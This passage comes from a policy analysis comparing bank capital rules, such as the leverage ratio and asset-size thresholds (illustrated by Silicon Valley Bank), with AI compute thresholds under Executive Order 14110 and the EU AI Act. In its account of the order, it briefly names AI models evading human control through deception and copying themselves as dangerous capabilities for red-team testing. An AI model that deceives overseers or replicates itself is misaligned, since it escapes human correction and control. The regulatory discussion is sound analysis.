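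Banks can also shrink their exposure on the days regulators measure it, a practice called window dressing. In a 2015 working paper on the repo market, Munyan found that non-US banks withdrew about $170 billion from triparty repo at the end of each quarter, roughly a tenth of the market. Many of these banks reported their leverage ratio as of the last day of the quarter. US banks have less reason to do this because their supplementary ratio uses daily averages for assets on the balance sheet. The Basel Committee later required large international banks to disclose daily averages for repo and similar transactions.

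In both cases, banks changed something the ratio did not measure, either the riskiness of their collateral or how much they borrowed between reporting dates. Averaging largely solves the reporting-date problem, but a leverage ratio cannot account for risk without becoming another risk-weighted rule. Proposals to cap an AI model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, raise a similar worry because developers could improve the model in other ways.

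### The exclusion of 2020

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Treasury market came under severe strain. Sellers outnumbered buyers, and dealers were reluctant to add to their holdings. On 1 April the Federal Reserve (2020) announced that holding companies could exclude Treasuries and reserves from their exposure until 31 March 2021. In May the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC (2020) offered insured banks the same option, but required any bank that took it up to seek approval before paying out capital.

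The exclusion was broader than the temporary one Basel III allows, which covers only central bank reserves, and the US agencies did not raise the minimum ratio to compensate.

The Federal Reserve expected the change to reduce holding companies' Tier 1 requirements by only about 2%, according to Orrick's *Fed changes supplementary leverage ratio rule to increase credit flow* (2020). The risk-weighted requirement limited the reduction because it still applied. Even so, a 2021 Basel Committee review found evidence that the exclusion allowed banks, especially systemically important ones, which had less capital to spare above the leverage requirement, to expand their Treasury holdings significantly.

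The Federal Reserve (2021) let the exclusion expire on schedule and promised to seek comment soon on changes to the ratio. In a statement quoted by the ABA Banking Journal, it acknowledged that growth in reserves and Treasuries might mean the ratio needed redesigning. The agencies did not publish a proposal until summer 2025. A 2018 attempt to lower the enhanced ratio never became a final rule.

### The recalibration of 2025

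The agencies adopted the new rule in November 2025. It left the definition of exposure and the 3% minimum alone and changed what the largest groups must have on top. Below, S is the holding company's systemic surcharge as a percentage:

Holding company, old: Tier 1 capital ÷ exposure > 3% + 2%

Holding company, new: Tier 1 capital ÷ exposure > 3% + S/2

Insured bank, old: Tier 1 capital ÷ exposure ≥ 6%

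Insured bank, new: Tier 1 capital ÷ exposure > 3% + min(1%, S/2)

US regulators calculate the surcharge by two methods and use the higher result in the risk-weighted requirement. For the leverage ratio they chose method 1, which follows the international standard and usually gives the lower figure. Chapman's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Final Rule* (2025) puts half of that surcharge at 0.5% to 1.25% for the current groups. Holding companies therefore need a leverage ratio of 3.5% to 4.25%, and their insured banks need 3.5% to 4%. A bank that falls short now faces limits on dividends and bonuses instead of losing its "well capitalized" status.

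A hypothetical group illustrates the effect. It has total assets of $880 billion, exposure of $1,000 billion, an average risk weight of 40% of exposure and a surcharge of 2%, and for simplicity its insured bank has the same balance sheet. The older leverage ratio still applies, at 4% of assets for the holding company and 5% for a well-capitalized bank.

| Tier 1 capital needed ($ billion) | Holding company, old | Holding company, new | Insured bank, old | Insured bank, new |
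|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted requirement | 49.2 | 49.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Supplementary leverage ratio | 50.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Older leverage ratio | 35.2 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Highest of the three | 50.0 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 44.0 |

The holding company's leverage requirement falls by a fifth, but its overall requirement hardly changes because the risk-weighted rule becomes the binding one. The insured bank's overall requirement falls by 27%.

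The official estimates show the same pattern. Tier 1 requirements fall by $13 billion, or less than 2%, for the eight holding companies, and by $219 billion, or about 28%, for their main insured banks. Most of the capital released from the insured banks must therefore stay within the group, though it could move to the broker-dealer or a foreign subsidiary.

On average, the supplementary requirement falls from about 100% of the risk-weighted requirement to about 75% at the holding companies, and from about 155% to about 100% at the main insured banks. It is no longer the highest requirement at any of the eight groups. It still exceeds the risk-weighted requirement at three of the nine main insured banks, but the older leverage ratio, also a crude measure, is higher still at those three and is therefore their binding requirement.

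The agencies also considered making the 2020 exclusion permanent instead of lowering the ratio. They estimated that this would have left the supplementary ratio requirement above the risk-weighted one at most of the main insured banks. Stephen Miran, a Federal Reserve governor, voted for the rule but also wanted an exclusion. Miran (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, argued that it is unreasonable to penalise banks for holding Treasuries and reserves when liquidity rules force them to. He preferred a permanent exclusion to another emergency one, which could look like a bailout for investors who had made bad decisions.

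The argument has some merit, but excluding assets from the ratio would give banks a strong reason to buy them. Some commenters on the proposal warned that banks would buy more long-dated Treasuries, which lose value when interest rates rise. These bonds already have a risk weight of 0%, so only the older leverage ratio would still require capital for those that banks hold as investments. Michael Barr, another governor, argued in his *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal* (2025) that if the United States excluded its own debt, other countries would exclude theirs, and capital would fall worldwide.

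### How often a floor should bind

Barr voted against the final rule, mainly because it cut capital requirements at the insured banks and weakened the leverage ratio as a backstop. He also warned that it would increase banks' incentive to understate risk. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025) said the largest groups had consistently lowered their risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets in recent years, which he described as gaming. The decline is real but weak evidence of gaming, because growth in Treasuries and reserves would have caused some of it even at banks that reported their risks honestly.

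His point about incentives is valid in either case. Under the old 5% ratio, the invented group needed $50 billion of capital no matter how little risk it reported. Under the new 4% ratio, it can cut its requirement from $49.2 billion to $40 billion by lowering its average risk weight from 40% to about 33%. As in Blum's model, a bank gains little by lying if the floor is close to what it would need when reporting its risk honestly, but a floor above that level lets it add risk without adding capital. To avoid both problems, regulators have to keep the floor slightly below the risk-weighted requirement, and the gap between the two changes as banks' assets change.

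Barr also doubted that the rule would help the Treasury market. He noted that most of the reduction was in the insured banks, while broker-dealers do most of the trading. Banks might also prefer to use the extra capacity for more profitable business. If they used it up in normal times, none would be left in a crisis.

The research that the agencies cite is mixed on how much the leverage ratio holds dealers back from the Treasury market. One study found that when unexpected events enlarged a banking group's balance sheet, its broker-dealer pulled back from that market, and more so if the group had little capital above its leverage requirement. Another found that dealers' internal risk limits also hold them back, and lowering the ratio does not relax those limits. The main dealers' Treasury holdings stayed at about 2.5% of the market from 2014 to 2024, excluding bonds owned by the Federal Reserve.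 That suggests the ratio did not stop dealers from growing with the market in ordinary conditions, but it is limited evidence of the ratio's effect in a crisis like March 2020.

Lisa Cook, the other governor who opposed the rule, was sympathetic to the change for holding companies but not to the cut for insured banks. In a statement of the same title, Cook (2025) doubted that a group could quickly move capital from, say, a foreign subsidiary to its insured bank if both were losing money. She also wanted to know the combined effect of this change and regulators' planned cuts to risk-weighted requirements.

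The new ratio took effect on 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt it from January. In October, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks were using the extra capacity to hold more Treasuries (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). The rule's supporters expected this, but it does not resolve Barr's doubt about a crisis.

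By then the risk-weighted capital rules were changing too. In March 2026 the agencies issued three proposals to replace a stricter 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Barr opposed all three and warned in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that they would reduce capital requirements when combined with planned changes to the stress tests. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) reported that large banks pressed for further changes as the consultation closed in June.

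Such cuts could undo the recalibration. The hypothetical group needs a 4% leverage ratio and has an average risk weight of 40%, so the two rules require the same capital when the risk-weighted requirement is 10%. If regulators lowered that requirement from 12.3% to less than 10% and left the surcharge unchanged, the leverage ratio would be binding again.

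## Asset-size lines for large US banks and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

US bank law also uses size thresholds, so a bank's total assets largely determine which rules it faces. Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly past one of these thresholds, and some of the stricter rules had not yet taken effect for it when it failed in March 2023. Regulators, politicians and the banking industry still disagree about whether tougher rules would have saved it.

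### From one line to four categories

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, required the Federal Reserve to set "enhanced prudential standards" for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, liquidity, risk management and plans for an orderly closure. They also included stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession.

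In 2018 Congress raised the asset-size line to $250 billion. The change immediately exempted groups with less than $100 billion from almost all the standards, and the new line took effect 18 months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* counted five domestic banks between $50 billion and $100 billion, and 11 between $100 billion and $250 billion.

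For banks in the upper band, the law kept only the stress tests that the Federal Reserve runs. The Federal Reserve may apply the other standards if it finds they would protect financial stability or the bank's soundness. The presumption favours the bank, so the regulator has to make the case for stricter rules, whereas under the EU AI Act the developer has to make the case against them.

The Federal Reserve used this discretion in 2019 to sort every bank with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. Category I contains the systemically important groups. Category II starts at $700 billion, Category III at $250 billion and Category IV at $100 billion. A smaller bank can move up a category if it has a lot of cross-border business, short-term wholesale funding, non-bank assets or off-balance-sheet commitments. None of these indicators measures how much a bank would lose if interest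 rates rose.

### What Silicon Valley Bank did not have to do

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, who deposited large sums during the investment boom of 2020 and 2021. Its group's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to about $211 billion. The bank put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so most depositors had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

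On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and said it needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The group had entered Category IV in 2021, but the rules allowed long transition periods. It did not have to start regular liquidity stress tests until the third quarter of 2022. Its first Federal Reserve stress test was due in 2024, and the capital buffer based on the results would have taken effect that October, more than a year and a half after the bank failed.

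In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve worked out which rules Silicon Valley Bank would have faced without the 2018 law and the 2019 categories. Some of the older rules applied to any group with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the bank passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020.

| Rule | What applied in March 2023 | What the older rules required | Would the bank have passed? |
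|---|---|---|---|
| Enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | No standard ratio | 100% of expected outflows | No: 91% in December 2022, 83% in February 2023 |
| Stable funding over one year | No standard ratio | 100% of the funding needed | Yes |
| Counting losses on bonds available for sale | Optional | Compulsory | Yes: core capital ratio falls from 12.1% to 10.4% |
| Supplementary leverage ratio | None | 3% | Yes |
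| Federal Reserve stress test | First in 2024 | Every year from 2020 | Unknown |

The liquidity rule is the only one the bank would clearly have failed. It would have missed the standard at every month-end from March 2022 to February 2023, with a shortfall in liquid assets of about $8 billion in December and $14 billion in February.

Silicon Valley Bank would have comfortably passed the capital tests. The core capital requirement, including the standard buffer, was 7% of risk-weighted assets. The stricter treatment of bond losses covered only bonds the bank might sell, leaving out its much larger losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity. A 3% leverage ratio would not have helped either, because it also relies on accounts that left out those larger losses.

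These estimates assume that the bank would have behaved the same way under different rules. The Federal Reserve points out that the bank might have held more liquid assets, or limited its size and foreign exposure to avoid the rules.

### Rules, supervisors and managers

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's board and managers first, for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become, and did too little to make it fix the problems they did find. Supervisors had issued 54 formal findings to the group since 2019.

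The review's fourth conclusion was that the looser rules and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made it harder for supervisors to act. But higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", according to the review, as quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Staff wrote the review in less than seven weeks and warned in its preface that they had the benefit of hindsight.

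Critics think the review put too much blame on the rules. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors, but names inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases as the third cause. In Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023), lawyers at Davis Polk, a firm that advises banks, compare the review with a later one by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. They write that the inspector general blamed the looser rules for the supervisors' mistakes only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

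The size of the run supports the critics. An extra $14 billion of liquid assets would have covered only a tenth of the $140 billion that depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw. Earlier stress tests also might not have revealed the danger, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios from 2020 to 2022 combined a recession with very low interest rates, and the bank was vulnerable to rising rates.

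The stronger argument for the older rules is about timing. The liquidity shortfall would have appeared by March 2022, when interest rates had only begun to rise and the bank could have sold bonds at a smaller loss. The bank would also have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter. If the line had stayed at $50 billion, the bank would have come under closer supervision before its fastest growth. The inspector general's exception concerns this period.

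A newer review puts less blame on the rules. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, presented initial findings from the consulting firm Starling. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners thought doing nothing was personally safer than risking a mistake. Bowman said the 2018 law had not caused the delays.

That finding deserves some caution. The Federal Reserve has not released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. The senators objected in their letter that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of the 2019 rule, which Bowman had voted for. The finding also concerns why supervisors were slow, not whether a liquidity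 requirement would have made the bank safer.

The older rules would probably not have stopped the run once it began, but they might have made it less likely. The 54 findings also show that any threshold has limits, because the extra scrutiny a bank can face after crossing it helps only if supervisors act on what they find.

### Designation by judgement

Under Dodd-Frank, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, decides case by case whether the distress of an insurer or other non-bank company could threaten the financial system. The law sets no automatic size line for these companies. Those the council designates come under Federal Reserve supervision and enhanced standards. The European Commission can also use its judgement to designate AI models.

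The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014. It argued that MetLife's collapse could spread losses to the firms exposed to it, or force the company to sell assets quickly enough to harm markets. The council had also designated the insurers AIG and Prudential, but Business Insurance (2016) reported that only MetLife went to court.

Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation in March 2016 and called the council's process "fatally flawed". Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) gives two grounds for the ruling. The council had not weighed the costs of designation, and it had examined what would happen if MetLife fell into financial distress without assessing how likely that was, even though its own guidance called for that assessment.

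The Treasury objected that the ruling left one of the most interconnected financial companies under weaker oversight. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018. Later that year the council released Prudential, the last company still under such a designation.

A bank with $250 billion in assets cannot avoid the enhanced standards by arguing that it is unlikely to fail. By designating companies individually, a regulator can cover a dangerous company that a size line would miss, but it has to defend its reasoning, and a wealthy company can contest every step. A size line is much easier to defend in court because the company can dispute only the size of its balance sheet.

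### Raising the lines

A fixed dollar line gets stricter over time because inflation and economic growth push banks over it without making them more important to the financial system. In January 2026 Bowman suggested linking the lines to nominal GDP, which would raise them by 41.8%, according to *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*.

By September the Federal Reserve was considering raising the $700 billion line to nearly $1 trillion, and the starting point for some requirements from $100 billion to about $150 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times) in *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). Only Congress can change certain other requirements, including the stress tests for banks with at least $100 billion. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the proposal was still in development and would adjust the lines every five years,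 according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Another proposal, made by the agencies in March 2026, would extend one of the rules that Silicon Valley Bank did not have to follow. Banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets would include in their capital most unrealised gains and losses on bonds available for sale, phased in over five years (Orrick, 2026). This would address a known weakness directly without moving a size line, though it would still leave out losses on bonds held to maturity.

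Banks say the present lines distort their decisions. Crossing $100 billion can cost tens of millions of dollars a year in compliance, and some banks hold back from mergers that would take them over a line. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of banks and savings institutions in ten years, according to Securities Times. The lines may have prevented some mergers, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how many.

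### Whether compute differs from size

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in April 2024 that compute is a worse basis for regulation than company size. Ball accepts that size thresholds create bad incentives, but notes that companies generally want to grow. But developers already want to cut their compute costs, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. As an example, Ball cites a Cohere model that, about a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

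The contrast with banks is partial. Some banks stay small to avoid rules, and the Federal Reserve thought Silicon Valley Bank might have done so under the older rules. But growth is profitable enough that many banks eventually cross an asset-size line, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

For AI developers, the effect of better training methods depends on what they do with the savings. Suppose new methods get a times as much capability from each operation, so that a developer could match its old model with 1/a of the compute. Then:

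new training compute = old training compute × a^(ε − 1)

Here ε, the elasticity of demand, measures how strongly the developer responds when capability becomes cheaper. If ε is 0, the developer wants the same capability as before and keeps the savings. If ε is 1, the developer spends the same amount on training and gets a better model. If ε is above 1, the developer spends more because each dollar buys more capability.

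Take a developer whose last model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, and suppose that a is 4:

| Developer's choice | ε | New training compute (FLOP) | Compute needed for the same model with old methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability, lower cost | 0 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Same training budget | 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Larger training budget | 1.5 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

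The new model falls below the threshold only in the first case. Ball's argument therefore applies more to developers who want to use less compute to match an existing model than to those competing to build the most capable one. Ball concedes that the leading developers aim for massive scale.

But frontier developers can also use their savings to increase capability in ways that don't add to training compute. For example, they can run a finished model for longer when it answers a question. The model's abilities then rise while its recorded training compute stays the same or falls, so a developer that wants more capability can still fall below the threshold.

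Compute thresholds are also harder to update than bank size lines. Inflation and growth both make a fixed dollar line cover too many banks, so linking the line to GDP can correct it. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise a compute threshold, because they bring more developers above it, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they make the models below it more capable.

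## Executive Order 14110 and its 10^26 reporting line

Executive Order 14110 was the "first living example" of a compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article by Pistillo and colleagues. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It required companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to send the federal government information about those models, including the results of any safety tests, but it did not require the companies to run such tests.

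### Three lines

The order (Federal Register, 2023) first defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if safeguards stop users from reaching these capabilities.

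A company cannot be sure before training whether a model will fit that description. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied its own until the department did so. Commerce proposed some changes in September 2024:

| Subject | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
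| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 100 gigabits per second, all in one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

The general line was roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run of that size would cost about $70 million, and they knew of no model that had officially reached the line by July 2024.

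At the same price per operation, a run at the biological line would cost only about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, which is a reason to set a lower line for them. But Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit these tools at all, because researchers know little about how the tools' abilities grow with compute, and because data quality matters more.

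The biological line also depended on the word "primarily". If that means more than half, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations was reportable with 51% biological data and exempt with 49%. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI company's research lab, warns that developers might keep the share low to avoid reporting. Pistillo and colleagues add that outsiders would find the share hard to verify.

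The cluster line measured speed instead of total operations. A cluster at the line has the rated speed of about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips and could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. A company did not have to report a cluster half that size, but could use it to train a reportable model in about 58 days at 40% of its rated speed.

### Disclosure without a duty to test

A company that was developing a covered model, or showed that it intended to, had to report its training plans and how it protected the training process from attack. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and how it guarded them against theft. Finally, it had to report how the model performed in red-team safety tests and what it had done to make the model safer.

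The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

None of these provisions required a company to run tests, and a company that had done no red-teaming had no results to report. Heim and Koessler write in their introduction that the order required red-teaming, but in their detailed discussion they say it did not, which matches the order's text. They argue that the reporting duty still pushed companies strongly towards testing, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. This pressure would work best on companies that cared about their standing with the government.

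The reporting provisions also set no consequence for a bad result. A bank must hold more capital when its own model shows higher risk, whereas a developer whose tests revealed a dangerous capability met its reporting duty by disclosing the result and any measures it had taken. The provisions gave Commerce no power to demand further safeguards or delay a release. Crossing the order's compute threshold therefore triggered disclosure, but no evaluation duties like those in the EU AI Act.

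### The legal basis and the proposed rule

The order's reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that makers of military equipment, satellites and security software already used AI, and that more capable models could improve their products. BIS argued that the government therefore needed to know which models US companies were building and whether they were reliable and secure enough for defence work.

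BIS also justified its questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks by arguing that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use these models. This is an indirect basis for safety oversight, and it justifies requiring information more easily than requiring tests. BIS's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), likewise presented the plan as an extension of its long-running surveys of defence suppliers.

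Under the proposed rule, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it had conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters. The rule would also count multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, the same convention behind the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token.

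The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

The order let Commerce change the thresholds without going back to the president or Congress. The secretary had to update the reporting conditions regularly, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a result that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would have taken about 3 × 10^25 when Trump revoked it. BIS still proposed to keep the general threshold at 10^26, but it invited comments on the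 number.

### What companies reported before the revocation

Before it proposed the rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Three days later, the White House said that developers of the most powerful systems would now have to report safety test results, according to a Fox News report by Norman-Diamond (2024).

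In October the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) said companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. The announcement named no companies and gave no results, and the Defense Production Act generally keeps such information confidential. Some of the test results may have come from models below the line, since no model was publicly known to have crossed it by that summer. The public record does not show whether the information changed any government decision.

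Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. Another order required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. BIS's rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Pistillo and colleagues, writing after the revocation, called the rule's fate uncertain.

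Trump signed a new order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's approach as voluntary national security oversight, without licensing or required advance approval. The 10^26 figure survived in state law because California reused it in SB 53.

### Compute as a first filter

While the order was in force, researchers and companies argued about what a compute threshold is for. Heim and Koessler compare compute, which is easy to measure, with capability tests, which track risk better but cost more and give less certain results. They conclude that a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, and that burdensome or final duties need a better measure.

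On this view, compute should determine which models get a closer look, and the findings should determine what safeguards they need. A company might have to protect a model's weights because of compute alone, but it should be free to relax that protection if the model turns out to be safe. Heim and Koessler make an exception for very high thresholds that affect only a few rich companies. For example, they have suggested that the largest providers of computing power should have to check who their customers are.

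Koessler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to decisions about whether a company may train or release a model. They would use capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards and would never use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Ideally, they would base such decisions on risk estimates, if those were more reliable.

Both papers consider the order broadly consistent with this role. But a filter can miss dangerous models. If one had been trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, its developer would not have had to report it, and nobody would have had to check whether it was dangerous. The case for such a filter therefore depends on where new dangers appear. Heim and Koessler expect them to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, whose capabilities are the hardest to predict.

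Pistillo and colleagues also argue, on legal grounds, that companies should be able to tell in advance whether a law applies to them. A developer can estimate its compute before training but can measure the model's capabilities reliably only afterwards, when it may already have spent tens of millions of dollars. Evaluation methods also vary, so a small difference in method could decide whether a model is covered. Compute is easier to verify because the companies that rent out chips already record how long customers use them.

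The legal case for a compute threshold also depends on keeping it current. Pistillo and colleagues propose regular reviews and suggest that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. They think compute could matter even without a threshold. In a negligence case, for example, a court might treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm.

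### The objection that compute tracks risk too loosely

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, published an influential critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. According to Cohere's primer, the paper's two main claims are that more compute does not reliably make a model more capable, and that greater capability does not reliably make it more dangerous.

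To support the first claim, the primer cites cleaner data, better model designs and improvements made after the main training run. It also lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B despite having 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion.

That comparison exaggerates the difference in compute because it counts only parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training a 180-billion-parameter model on about 0.7 trillion. The examples also show newer small models overtaking older large ones, but the most capable models at any given time could still be those trained with the most compute. A better test is whether developers can build frontier models below the 10^26 line. Anthropic later said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below it,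 including some that advanced the frontier.

The second claim is that risk also depends on a model's training data, its safety training and how people use it. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, without asking whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a live wire. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that normally steers away from toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that goal, it produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates within six hours. Such a tool would probably have fallen outside even the order's lower threshold, which covered only models trained mainly on biological sequences.

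Heim and Koessler accept much of this. For example, they would regulate discrimination in hiring through rules on how employers use AI, whatever the model's size. But they argue that Hooker pays too little attention to how limited compute's role is in existing laws. They also distinguish evading the line from improving methods. A developer who stays under the line by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, while better methods arrive gradually and regulators can adjust the line for them.

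Cohere suggests that governments combine compute with other measures, or cover whichever models score near the top on regularly updated benchmarks. The benchmark rule would keep up with the most capable models without constant revision. But a developer would learn only after training whether its model was covered, and could deliberately train a model to score badly. Some models would also always be covered, even if none were dangerous.

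### Who would bear the cost without a line

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, replied to the critics. It argues that governments need to look for dangerous capabilities before they cause harm, but that thorough tests are slow and expensive. Without a threshold, it argues, every developer would have to pay for these tests, which would ruin many start-ups and leave the market to the largest companies. The article therefore favours testing only models above a compute line, restricting them only if the tests find a danger, and raising the line if they find none.

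The argument is persuasive against a law requiring thorough tests of every model, but less so against Cohere's proposal to add other measures, because a regulator could use a cheap benchmark to choose which smaller models need thorough testing. It also applies only indirectly to the order, which did not require tests. Without a reporting line, the order would have required many small developers to file reports, which would have been a nuisance but a much smaller burden than full evaluations.

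Transformer accepts that compute may become a worse guide to capability as models improve through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers, or through longer computation when they answer. It suggests either counting that compute too or covering any model about as capable as those above the line. It calls the second option "a bit of a fudge", and that option brings back the problem of finding such models without testing them.

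The order's light duties answer the part of the objection that concerns harmless large models. The developer of such a model spent a few hundred hours on paperwork and could still release it. The light duties also weaken Cohere's concern that compute thresholds would draw safety staff away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. But they do not address dangerous models below the line, which developers did not have to report.

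The order's light reporting requirements were also a reason to set the line lower. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, so lighter ones can justify lower thresholds. They estimate that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. A company that could afford that could probably afford the reports. A lower line would have given officials more to read, and falling chip prices would have extended the requirements to smaller companies over time. But the government would have received information about models that already existed, including GPT-4.

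## The EU AI Act's rebuttable presumption at 10^25

The European Union set its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the US figure, and attached much heavier duties to it, the reverse of what Heim and Koessler recommend. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, partly makes up for this by letting developers argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt from those duties. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, apply them to models below the threshold.

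### Two routes into the class

The Act's strictest rules for AI models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech, for example, is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

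A systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because many people use the model or because the model could harm public health, security or society on a large scale.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, places a model in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model also belongs in the class if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

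*Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, explains the choice of compute by calling it "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities. It describes the 10^25 figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. The European Commission can make these changes through delegated acts, without a new law.

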